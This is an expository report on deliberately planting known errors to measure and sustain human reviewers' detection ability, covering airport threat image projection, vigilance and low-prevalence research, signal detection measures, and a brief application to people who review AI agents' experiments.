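# Planting known errors to test and maintain human reviewers' ability to find them

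## What planted errors are and what they are used for

A planted error is a mistake or hazard that an organisation deliberately puts into work, in a place it has recorded, to see whether the people who check the work find it. In airport security, for example, software adds a fictional bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's harmless hand luggage. If the screener presses the threat button, a message on the monitor explains that the bomb was fictional. If the screener lets the bag pass, the software stops the conveyor belt and displays a message about the missed threat. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described this procedure when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was beginning to install the equipment at large airports.

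In April 2006, a screener at Hartsfield-Jackson airport in Atlanta saw a suspicious device and pressed the button, but a software failure kept the message "This is a test" from appearing (Schneier, 2006, *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*). She told her supervisor, and staff searched the bags by hand for an object that did not exist. Officials closed the security checkpoints for two hours, which affected at least 120 flights, according to AviationPros' *Glitch caused Atlanta airport shutdown*.

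### The trouble with rare errors

Airport managers can count the bags that screeners stop but not the dangerous bags they let through, because a miss leaves no trace unless harm follows. The same is true of factory inspection and code review. If errors are frequent, someone will later find a few of the missed ones, which gives the reviewer a rough idea of their own record. But if errors turn up only once in several years, no one can tell from the records whether a reviewer would catch every error or has stopped looking.

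Psychologists began to study such work systematically during the Second World War. British airborne radar operators, though well trained and clearly motivated, missed more signals from German submarines the longer they were on watch. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research written with tank crews in mind, recounts that the psychologist N. H. Mackworth built a simulated radar display and found that accuracy dropped by about 10 percent in the first half hour.

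In *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection*, written for the FAA, Cormier and Fobes (1996) described airport screening as an even worse case because the thing screeners look for "almost never occurs". They predicted that even well-trained screeners would decline in two ways. Screeners would forget the procedure for examining a doubtful image because they had no recent experience of what threats look like. They would also grow reluctant to report anything because nearly every report turns out to be a false alarm and causes some unpleasantness. These were predictions, not results, but they distinguish a loss of skill from a loss of willingness, which need different remedies.

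### Bainbridge's irony of automation

Automation makes failures rarer, so people lose the practice they need to handle them. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* about the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not automate, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Both tasks depend on skills that operators used to maintain by running the plant. Manual control gets clumsy without use. A formerly expert operator may set the process swinging around its target when they would once have settled it with a few well-timed moves. Knowledge also depends on practice, because people recall most easily what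 they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators who only watch get neither kind of practice. Yet they need more skill than usual when they take over, because something is already wrong. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

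Bainbridge also took from Mackworth's experiments that people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log is a weak remedy, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

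Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for part of each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator, where a trainer can stage rare events that they do not expect. She thought it was a mistake to make the automatic system fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. This objection does not apply to fictional bombs, since a bomb in a bag gives a screener no reason to doubt the X-ray machine. It applies more strongly when people review the automated system's own output, because a reviewer who keeps finding planted errors there may come to think the system is worse than it is, unless the organisers reveal afterwards which errors they planted.

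### Four purposes

Organisations plant errors for four purposes, and a design that suits one of them can spoil another.

*Measuring a reviewer* means finding out how well a particular person detects errors. A fair comparison needs items of equal difficulty for everyone and reviewers who behave as they would on an ordinary day. Live work makes this difficult because, as Cormier and Fobes noted, supervisors sometimes help with a decision and nobody controls which bags arrive during a given screener's shift. They therefore planned a separate test away from the checkpoint, with a standard set of images. They acknowledged that threats were so common in this test that screeners might report them more readily than they would at work.

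When the aim is *sustaining attention and skill*, the organisers want to change the reviewer, so they plant errors regularly and give immediate feedback. Cormier and Fobes expected the benefits of practice to last longer if it was spread over many working days rather than given in a single block, and expected an unpredictable schedule to work better than a fixed one. But scores collected during this practice may overstate how well the same reviewer would perform without it. Some specialists also doubt the method. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Vigilance* (2011), a reference article on sustained attention at work, advises against fake targets because they lead people to raise more false alarms as well as find more targets. It recommends telling inspectors plainly how much a miss matters compared with a false alarm instead.

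Planted errors can also be used for *estimating how many errors remain*, which assesses the work rather than the reviewer. Suppose that reviewers find 8 of 10 planted errors, along with 40 natural ones, meaning errors that nobody planted. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, the 40 are about four-fifths of the natural errors, and roughly 10 remain. If the planted errors are somewhat too easy to find, this estimate will be too low, although a comparison between two reviewers may still be valid.

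*Testing a whole organisation's response* covers what happens after someone notices a problem, or after nobody does. The failure in Atlanta turned a routine check on one screener into an unplanned test of this kind. She had to alert her supervisor, others had to search the bags, and officials had to decide whether to close the checkpoints. The head of the Transportation Security Administration apologised for the delays and said he was pleased with how the screeners had performed.

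One tool can serve several of these purposes at once, which makes them easy to confuse. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* credits the airport software with making threats less rare, giving screeners feedback and measuring their performance, all through the same images. The main practices are these:

- Airports use threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts fictional weapons and bombs into X-ray images of bags.
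- Inspectors run covert tests, in which someone carries a real prohibited item through a checkpoint without warning the staff.
- Clinical laboratories process samples whose results the organisers know and the laboratory does not.
- Software teams seed defects in code before colleagues inspect it.
- Researchers insert errors into manuscripts and send them to peer reviewers, who found between a quarter and a third of them in the trials that *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises.
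- Instructors confront pilots and nuclear operators with failures in a simulator.
- Engineers break parts of running computer systems on purpose and watch how the systems and their staff cope.

### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Reporting a faulty item is a hit, passing it is a miss, and reporting a sound item is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of errors that the reviewer reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer reports. Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain an error.

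Take two reviewers who each check 10,000 items at a prevalence of 1%, so that 100 items contain an error and 9,900 are sound.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Errors found | 80 | 60 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 40 |
| Sound items reported | 495 | 99 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.49 | 2.58 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.40 | 1.04 |

By hit rate alone, A is much the better reviewer. The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain for researchers who want to use it. The theory supposes that every item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that an error is present. Faulty items give more on average, but the amount varies for both kinds, so the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The reviewer reports an item whenever the evidence passes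 a certain level, the criterion. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. For A, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.05) is −1.645, which gives a d′ of 2.49. For B, the values are 0.253 and −2.326, which gives a d′ of 2.58. A d′ of zero would mean the reviewer could not tell faulty items from sound ones. c locates the criterion relative to the point where the two curves cross. Both reviewers' criteria are above that point, but B's is much higher, so B needs more evidence than A before flagging an item.

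So A and B are almost equally able to recognise errors, but B is more reluctant to report them. A manager who looked only at hit rates might send B for training in recognising errors, when B needs to hear that a missed error does more harm than a wasted check. Or the manager might prefer B's reluctance, because more than one in three of B's reports is right, compared with about one in seven of A's, and someone has to follow up the wrong ones. Stanislaw and Todorov give an industrial example in which the remedy depended on this distinction. Quality-control inspectors often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has changed, and remedies based on that finding would fail if the cause were declining sensitivity. Rarity can also change the criterion, and that change accounts for much of the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets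 when targets are rare.

A high hit rate can also hide poor ability. A third reviewer who matched A's 80% but reported 40% of the sound items would have a d′ of only 1.09, and anyone can reach 100% hits by reporting everything (ILO Encyclopaedia). Real reviewers do differ this much in their readiness to report. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, followed 333 cabin-baggage screeners for seven months and found that individual alarm rates on bags with no planted image ranged from 0% to 19%. A few of those alarms may have been genuine finds, which the system recorded in the same way, but hardly enough to explain the range. Some tests of machines are weaker because they don't measure false alarms. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best AI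 system caught 71 of them. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the 71 could reflect good judgement, a tendency to report everything, or some of each.

The near-tie between A and B rests on an assumption, though. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that d′ is independent of the criterion only if both distributions are normal and equally wide. In baggage screening they seem not to be. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had 31 security officers inspect simulated X-ray images under instructions to decide either as usual or more liberally. Their d′ fell when they reported more liberally, which should not happen to a pure measure of ability. A likely reason is that prohibited items vary in difficulty, which spreads out the evidence from bags that contain one. Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating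 a second measure beside d′:

d<sub>a</sub> = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

The term s is the width of the distribution for sound items divided by the width for faulty ones, and it was about 0.5 in a further experiment with 124 officers. With that value, A scores 2.10 and B scores 1.79, so A is ahead after all. Errors in code or experiments surely vary in difficulty too, so a similar correction may apply there. Organisers can check by asking reviewers to rate their confidence in each judgement and using the ratings to estimate s.

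### Reviewers of AI-run experiments

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little direction, now run many machine-learning experiments. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate that people see less than 0.01% of agents' activity inside the leading companies. They found no published test of how well human reviewers catch the problems that automated monitors pass on or miss, and they propose planting flaws to find out. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to the people who oversee agents, and suggest using planted errors to notice when these overseers' judgement is getting worse. Can planted errors show how many natural ones reviewers miss, and can regular drills keep reviewers able to find them?

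## How often to plant errors: experiments on rare targets

If people miss errors because errors are rare, planting extra ones should help them find the natural ones. Psychologists have tested this idea mostly with visual search, in which people look through a cluttered picture and decide whether it contains a particular object. Planting usually raises the share of targets that people find. But people often also wrongly flag more items that contain no target, and they may improve only at finding the kinds of target that the organisers plant.

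### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task and varied how often a target appeared. Volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

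Wolfe and a larger group followed this up in 2007 by having volunteers search simulated X-ray images for guns and knives. The volunteers again missed many more when prevalence fell from 50% to 2%. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) explain in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that the main cause was a stricter criterion, meaning that volunteers grew less willing to call a doubtful object a weapon.

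*False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (Schwark, Sandry and colleagues, 2012) proposes that people miss a larger share of rare targets because they try to keep their misses and false alarms about equal in number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 images, half of which contain a target. With 50 misses and 50 false alarms, they miss 10% of the targets and wrongly report 10% of the other images. If only 10 images contain a target, 4 misses and 4 false alarms mean missing 40% of the targets while wrongly reporting 0.4% of the other images. Schwark and colleagues tested the idea by giving volunteers false feedback that exaggerated their misses, and the volunteers then found more of the rare targets.

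People also stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything. In 2010, Wolfe and Van Wert combined the two causes in a model with two separate decisions. The searcher decides whether there is enough evidence to call each object a target, and when to give up on the whole image. Wolfe and Van Wert also raised prevalence to 98% to test whether people miss rare targets only because they get into the habit of quickly answering "no". If so, people who almost always see a target should get into the habit of quickly answering "yes". Volunteers made more false alarms but did not answer "yes" any faster, according to the abstract that Schneier (2010) reposted in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*.

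Eye tracking supports the idea that searchers quit early. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects per image as targets become rarer. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, report that in most misses the searcher never looked at the target.

The two causes lead to different predictions about planting. If reviewers have become too strict, frequent planted errors should make them more willing to report, so hits and false alarms should rise together while sensitivity stays the same. If they have been quitting too early, planted errors should make them search longer, so they should take more time but find more errors of every kind, including kinds that nobody planted.

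### Wilkinson's artificial signals

The best-known early result in favour of planting errors comes from a 1964 experiment by the psychologist R. T. Wilkinson. People doing a one-hour inspection task detected 40% of its 8 real signals. When Wilkinson added 40 artificial signals and told people their results, they detected 90% of the real ones. Artificial signals did not help when people got no reward for detecting them.

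So besides a higher rate of signals, people needed a reason to care about the artificial ones. Consistent with this, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) later found in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* that rewarding people for finding a target reduces the low-prevalence effect.

Still, 90% is probably too optimistic for people who review documents or code. Wilkinson's was a vigilance experiment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that observers in vigilance research usually watch for brief signals, whereas a medical image stays in view until the expert moves on. An observer whose mind wanders for two seconds can miss a brief signal for good. Planted signals that keep the observer alert can therefore help more in vigilance work than in a review where people can look again. Some of the gain may also have come from people reporting signals more readily.

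### Seven experiments and one clear success

In their 2007 work, Wolfe and colleagues mostly tried to cure the low-prevalence effect. Peltier and Becker count seven experiments and only one technique that raised the hit rate.

One of the failures was a "speeding ticket", a warning to volunteers who answered too quickly. They took longer afterwards but found no more targets. Peltier and Becker suspect the volunteers had already decided and were just waiting before pressing the button. If so, requiring reviewers to spend a minimum time on each item would achieve little.

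A second searcher did not help much either, because when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe this result and an experiment on decoys, extra targets that made finds seem less rare. When volunteers were looking for any tool, including one tool in many of the images helped them find a rare one. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. By this account, decoys worked when people thought of the decoy and the rare target as the same kind of thing.

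Bursts of frequent targets were the clear success. Volunteers first practised on 300 images, half of which contained a target. They then searched 1,000 images at 2% prevalence without feedback, interrupted by ten bursts of 40 images at 50% prevalence with feedback. Their miss rate was no higher in the 2% images than in the 50% images. The bursts added 200 targets to the 20 already there, which raised the overall share of images with a target to about 16%. But false alarms rose, and d′ stayed about the same. The volunteers had kept the looser criterion that suits a task with many targets.

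The bursts had more effect on trained people. In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues tested newly trained US airport officers and found that they also miss rare targets. A burst of frequent threats loosened the officers' criterion during the burst and in the low-prevalence images that followed. Their d′ also rose, even though Sterchi and colleagues found that a looser criterion by itself lowers d′ in baggage images. An earlier study of cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer, had the same outcome. Chen and Howe suggest that bursts raise sensitivity only for material in which rarity had lowered it.

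The effects of a burst outlast it, but not for long. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) had online volunteers judge images of skin lesions in two successive blocks, covering every combination of high or low prevalence with or without feedback. A block of rare targets with feedback left people stricter in the next block. Chen and Howe estimate that the effect of a burst lasts for a few dozen images, which is an argument for spreading planted errors through the work.

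Researchers have since tried many other remedies, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed. Filming people while they searched improved detection overall, but they still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones. Showing people half of the picture at a time did not help. Peltier and Becker tried marking the parts of a picture that a searcher had not yet looked at. The first version seemed to help, but two variations made people perform worse and another experiment found no effect.

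Another approach removed the low-prevalence effect completely. Taylor and colleagues asked volunteers to pick the item that most resembled the target in every display, whether or not a target was there. But searchers then flag an item every time, and someone has to decide which ones to take seriously. When Gillies and Kosovicheva had volunteers make that decision themselves, as a second step, the effect came back.

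### Scattering single planted targets

Becker and colleagues wanted to know whether organisers could scatter planted targets one at a time through the work. This is closer to how airports use threat image projection, and it lets organisers follow a person's performance over time. In their four experiments, students searched for letters.

In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among shapes resembling the letter L. An ordinary block had 250 displays, a tenth of them with a T, and gave no feedback. In another block, half of the students saw the same kind of displays with 50 planted Ts scattered among them. After each planted T, the student saw a red circle marking it and a message to take a moment to look. The other students got a single burst of 50 displays, half of them with a T, and feedback on all 50.

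Both methods raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays, with no reliable difference between them. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students also took longer to decide that a display had no target, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8, which at first suggested that planting works by making people search longer before they give up.

The second experiment tested whether the benefit would spread to other targets. 160 students looked for either a T among Ls or an O among Qs, two targets that look almost nothing alike. The researchers varied how many of the 50 planted displays showed each letter. The table gives the gain in hit rate as an effect size, which is the average gain divided by how much the gain varied between students. The share of all displays is calculated from the design, in which each letter appeared in 15 of the 150 ordinary displays.

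| Share of planted displays with the letter | Planted displays with the letter | Share of all displays with the letter | Gain in hit rate (effect size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7.5% | −0.16 |
| 20% | 10 | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 25 | 20.0% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 40 | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 50 | 32.5% | 0.82 |

Students got much better at finding a letter that appeared in all the planted displays, but no better at finding one that appeared in none of them. The small loss in the top row could be chance, but it may be real, because planting made the unplanted letter rarer. Each letter appeared in 10% of displays without planting, and adding fifty displays with the other letter reduced the unplanted letter's share to 7.5%.

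Students again took longer over displays without a target, but planting did not help them find the unplanted letter, which is hard to explain if they were simply searching more thoroughly. Becker and colleagues therefore tracked the eyes of 32 students in a third experiment, with 24 letters per display and one of the two target letters making up 80% of the planted targets. Planting raised the hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6%. When no target was present, students looked at about as many letters with planting (16.8) as without it (16.5), but they looked first at letters that resembled the often-planted target. They less often failed to look at a target, but were just as likely as before to look straight at one and not recognise it.

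So planting changed where the students looked. This third mechanism would not be expected from a stricter criterion or early quitting, and it explains why the benefit was so narrow. The result doesn't rule out longer searching in other tasks, because the display was larger this time, response times varied more, and students who know that a machine is tracking their eyes may search carefully anyway.

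In the fourth experiment, 81 students repeated the 80/20 arrangement, but only about half of them got feedback on the planted targets. Planting raised the hit rate from 70.5% to 78.9% for the often-planted letter. For the other letter it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. The gain from planting did not differ reliably between students with and without feedback, so most of the benefit seems to come from making a target feel common. Feedback may still help, because only the students who got it improved at the rarely planted letter, though the evidence for that improvement was weak. Students without feedback also missed about 30% of the planted targets, and the targets they missed could not have made targets seem more common to them.

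Much larger numbers from outside the laboratory also show that people who constantly meet common targets can still miss rare kinds. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found that detection of each kind rose with the logarithm of how often it appeared. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

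### When feedback makes people stricter

Wilkinson, Wolfe and Becker all gave feedback with their planted targets, but Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that feedback can make the effect worse. They pooled 62 comparisons of low prevalence (1–30%) with medium prevalence (40–60%) from 29 publications.

When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, with an average shift in criterion of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity did not change reliably. The shift was about 0.97 larger in studies that gave feedback after every image than in studies that gave none, although the interval around that difference was wide (0.08 to 1.86). Feedback summaries at the end of a block made no detectable difference, but all six of those comparisons came from one publication.

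Lyu and colleagues had already found the same pattern within single experiments. In one, 51 people judged whether coloured dots were blue or not, and after 200 dots the share of blue ones dropped without warning from 50% to 10%. With feedback, people became stricter about what counted as blue, but without it they became more lenient and accepted purplish dots they would have rejected before.

Their explanation is that people without feedback know only how often they answer "yes", and when that happens less often they may start to say "yes" more readily to restore the balance. People with feedback also learn about their mistakes. When targets are rare, most of these mistakes are false alarms, so people correct them by saying "yes" less. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar reversal in letter search. The 106 people who got feedback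 missed a larger share of rare targets, while the 98 without feedback missed no more than usual but raised more false alarms.

The pooled result has weaknesses. Caruso and colleagues compared results across studies that may have differed in more than feedback, and they could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Larger studies also tended to find smaller shifts, which can happen when small studies with unimpressive results stay unpublished, though Caruso and colleagues think differences between the studies are a more likely reason. Together, the pooled result and the direct experiments are fairly strong evidence that feedback on every item can make people stricter.

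This is consistent with the benefit that Becker and colleagues found, because they gave feedback only on planted targets, so students learned from every message that a target had been there. If someone gets feedback on every image at 2% prevalence, 98 out of 100 messages are about an image without a target, and the person learns that targets hardly ever appear. The burst in Becker's first experiment falls between these two cases. Half of its messages were about displays without a target, and the hit rate still rose. The effect of feedback seems to depend on how common targets are among the items that get it.

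In live work this is mostly settled, since organisers know the right answer only for the items they have prepared. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check identity documents, points out that if the truth about every document were known, nobody would need to check them. Planted errors also let organisers warn people about their real misses without exaggerating them. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota exaggerated people's misses in a mock breast-screening task, and Caruso and colleagues report that this made people too ready to report cancer.

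Reviewers in live work seldom learn whether they were right, so their criterion for reporting a target may be less strict than that of laboratory volunteers who got feedback on every image. If so, planted errors have less to correct than the most striking laboratory results suggest.

### Planted targets or a second reader

An organisation with the resources to plant errors could use them for something else instead, such as having a second person check part of the work. Chen and Howe compared these options for breast screening and at first had high hopes for planting.

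In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a third decides when they disagree. Chen and Howe proposed using one reader per image instead. Each reader would then have half as many real images to read and would use the time saved for catch trials. These are extra images that always contain a target, and readers get immediate feedback on them. Chen and Howe simulated both systems with university students and told the students what the catch trials were for. Targets appeared in 4% of the test images, and adding the catch trials raised the share of images with a target to 44%. Other students then checked what the readers had reported.

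In the first experiment the target was a faint T on a noisy background. Catch trials probably raised both the hit rate (odds of about 9 to 1) and the false-alarm rate (about 6 to 1), but the odds that they raised d′ were only about 3 to 1. The second experiment used fuzzy discs to imitate malignant tumours and sharp-edged discs to imitate benign ones, on a background that readers easily mistook for a target. Catch trials again probably raised the hit rate, but false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%, and d′ was about as likely to be lower as higher. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

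The readers or the people who checked their reports must have become more inclined to judge that a target was present. The rules for confirming a report do not explain the extra false alarms, because two people could each raise an alarm about an image under the old system and only one could under the new system. If everyone had judged as before, the new system would have produced fewer reports of every kind.

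The two studies made different comparisons, so Chen and Howe's result doesn't necessarily contradict Becker and colleagues' success with planting. Becker and colleagues compared students' performance with planted targets to the same students' performance working alone without them. Chen and Howe compared their readers with a pair of readers, which is harder to beat. A system that lets one reader match the sensitivity of two might be worth having if the organisation can tolerate the false alarms. It is also uncertain whether a second reader helps with rare targets in particular, since Becker and colleagues cite one study that found a benefit and one that did not.

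The material matters more. A T is easy to tell from an L once someone looks at it, so a student who becomes more willing to report a target will still make few false alarms. False alarms were so rare in Becker's experiments that the researchers could not calculate d′. They infer from the eye movements that sensitivity may have improved. A fuzzy disc on a noisy background is hard to judge even when someone looks straight at it, so a looser criterion produces many false alarms. Chen and Howe's two experiments differ in this same way.

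The disappointing result calls for caution because the study was small. Only 13 students read images under both systems in each experiment, and none was a radiologist. A poor match between planted and real targets cannot explain the result, because the two looked exactly alike. The flat d′ probably does not hide an improvement either, as it could in baggage images, because a second measure that does not assume bell-shaped distributions gave the same pattern.

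Much of the review of code and experiments probably resembles the fuzzy discs. A reviewer may look straight at an odd learning rate and not know whether it is a mistake. If so, planting errors should make reviewers more willing to query such choices, and the organisation has to decide how many needless queries it will accept for each extra error found.

### Rate, feedback and variety

Planting faulty items alongside the real work costs more the higher the organiser wants to push prevalence. Suppose reviewers check N items, of which a share p already contain errors, and the organiser wants the share to be P. The number of extra faulty items is

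x = N × (P − p) / (1 − P)

If 1% of 1,000 items naturally contain errors, raising the prevalence of errors to 10% takes 100 extra items with planted errors, raising it to 25% takes 320, and raising it to 44% takes about 768. If the organiser instead plants errors in sound items that reviewers already have to check, it takes 90, 240 and 430 planted errors, and reviewers have no more items to read.

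In the experiments with bursts, scattered targets and catch trials, 16% to 44% of all items contained targets, so they provide little evidence about a programme that plants errors in 1% or 2% of the work. Other studies suggest that small amounts could still be useful. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion grew steadily with the gap in prevalence, with no sign of a threshold that organisers must reach. If the logarithmic pattern that Mitroff and Biggs found holds for planted errors, raising a kind of error from 0.1% to 1% of items helps as much as raising it from 1% to 10%. For 1,000 items, the first increase takes about 9 planted errors and the second takes about 100 more. An organiser with a small budget should therefore begin with the rarest kinds of error that would do serious harm, and should scatter them, because the effect of a burst fades.

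Reviewers should get feedback immediately after each planted error, especially if they missed it, and some credit for each one they find. To discourage false alarms too, organisers can add items they know to be sound and give feedback on those as well. They should keep these to about half of the items with feedback, as in Becker's burst, because reviewers who are told many times in a row that nothing was wrong would learn to expect no errors.

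Variety is the hardest to provide, because each kind of error has to be planted separately. Planting ten kinds at 1% each puts errors in 10% of all items. An organiser who plants only one kind to save money may get reviewers who are excellent at finding that kind but no better, or slightly worse, at finding the others.

How many kinds of error there are depends on how reviewers group them. T and O are an extreme case, chosen because they look so different. In Wolfe's bursts, the planted guns and knives differed from those in the ordinary images, and people still improved. Becker and colleagues think that a mixture of guns, knives and bombs might prepare a searcher for weapons in general, though they have not tested this. Someone who reviews machine-learning experiments might group test data that slipped into the training set with an unfair comparison with an older model, as "ways to get a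 result that is too good", or might see the two as having as little in common as a T and an O. An organiser can find out by planting most kinds of error regularly and a few only occasionally, then checking whether reviewers also get better at finding the occasional ones.

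## Planting errors in live work: threat image projection at airports

At airports, threat image projection (TIP) adds fictional items to about 1–4% of bags, according to Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. This is far less often than in the laboratory studies, which put targets into 16% to 44% of images. Many countries require TIP, and some airports have used it for more than two decades, so it is a good case for studying what happens when organisations plant errors in live work.

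### How a fictional item reaches the screener

A TIP library is a collection of X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and their parts, which specialists record from various angles. In Implementing Regulation 2015/1998, which sets detailed rules for aviation security in the EU, the European Commission (2015) required at least 1,000 images of 250 different threats for computer-based training. For TIP itself to count as a screener's regular training, the library had to contain at least 6,000 images of 1,500 threats, and the screener had to spend at least a third of their working hours on machines that use TIP. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) amended these rules, so the current figures may differ.

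An administrator sets the share of bag images that will include a fictional item. The software then picks an item from the library, places it in the image of a passenger's bag and blends the two. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the item needs a colour and brightness that fit its own material and whatever overlaps it. The software must also sharpen the edges of the item and the bag in the same way.

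Screeners get no warning when the software adds a threat image. A screener who sees a threat presses a key, and the message that follows depends on whether the software had added an image.

| | Fictional item in the image | No fictional item in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Screener presses the key | "Found" message | "Nothing projected" message |
| Screener lets the bag pass | "Missed" message | No message |

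After a find or a miss, the fictional item stays on the screen with the message, so the screener can see what they found or overlooked. Once the screener clears the message, the software removes the item. The screener then has to inspect the bag again, because it could also contain a real weapon. The system stores the result under the screener's personal login for at least 12 months.

The screener may only glance at the rest of the bag during that second inspection, having just learned that the alarming object was never there. The "nothing projected" message is also easy to misread. It means that whatever the screener saw really is in the bag, but someone who has come to expect that every bomb is a test could take it as an all-clear and let a real bomb onto an aircraft. Staff in Atlanta made the opposite mistake when they took a fictional device for a real one.

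"Nothing projected" may also be the message that screeners see most often. Suppose a screener inspects 1,000 bags, 20 of them with a fictional item, and finds 88% of those items. The screener sees about 18 "found" messages and 2 "missed" ones. If they also press the key for 5% of the other 980 bags, they see 49 "nothing projected" messages. Laboratory studies suggest that people become more reluctant to report a target when most of the mistakes they hear about are false alarms, so TIP could have this effect on some screeners. This is only an inference, and screeners may not take the message as criticism, since some of those bags do need a search.

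Repetition can also cause complacency. Screeners who repeatedly see the same images may learn to recognise those images rather than weapons in general, and then relax when a bag contains none of the familiar shapes. Becker and colleagues' letter searches give some reason to worry about this, because planting had only a narrow benefit in them. Airports can reduce the problem by regularly replacing part of the image library.

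### Projected items and prepared bags

The software can also show a complete, prepared image of a different bag that already contains a threat, instead of adding an item to the image of a passenger's bag. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre that sells software for analysing TIP results, explains where airports use each method. They mostly project single items at cabin-baggage checkpoints, where the screener sits next to the machine and can see the bags going in. They mostly use prepared images for hold baggage, and also for cabin baggage when screeners work in a separate room. The EU allows prepared images only if the screener cannot see the real bags, because a screener who saw a rucksack on the belt and a suitcase on the screen would know it was a test.

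Prepared images allow better quality control because someone can check each one before it enters the library and discard any that look wrong, whereas nobody checks a projected image before the screener sees it. But prepared images are easier to remember, because the whole bag reappears and not just the weapon. The EU therefore requires a system and library large enough that a screener should not see the same prepared image twice within 12 months. If a screener inspects 100,000 images a year and 2% of them are prepared, the library would need 2,000 different prepared images.

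Airports could also use prepared images to measure false alarms accurately. For passengers' own bags, they can record only what CASRA calls the non-TIP alarm rate, which mixes false alarms with genuine finds. The organisers know everything that is in a prepared image, so they could add some harmless bags and count how often screeners report them. However, the EU's definition of a prepared image covers only bags that contain a threat.

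### What follows from a low score

At many airports in the EU, screeners whose hit rate falls below the minimum must take remedial training and pass an image-interpretation test before they return to screening. CASRA also describes a limit on the non-TIP alarm rate, which stops screeners from reaching the minimum by pressing the key for every bag. If a screener has seen too few fictional items, CASRA's software can mark them for re-evaluation instead of passing or failing them. In the next training session, it can also bring back the items a screener missed. The library must also meet standards, including a maximum overall hit rate, so airports have to remove images that almost everyone finds.

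The UK requires TIP for cabin baggage and checks the images centrally. When it left the EU, it kept its own version of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015). Airports choose from the approved libraries listed in the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2016), which the department still updates. The defence company QinetiQ creates the threat items and reviews the libraries that other companies build from them, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. It also analyses the results from UK airports every month for the regulators. These analyses can show when an airport's system no longer meets the requirements.

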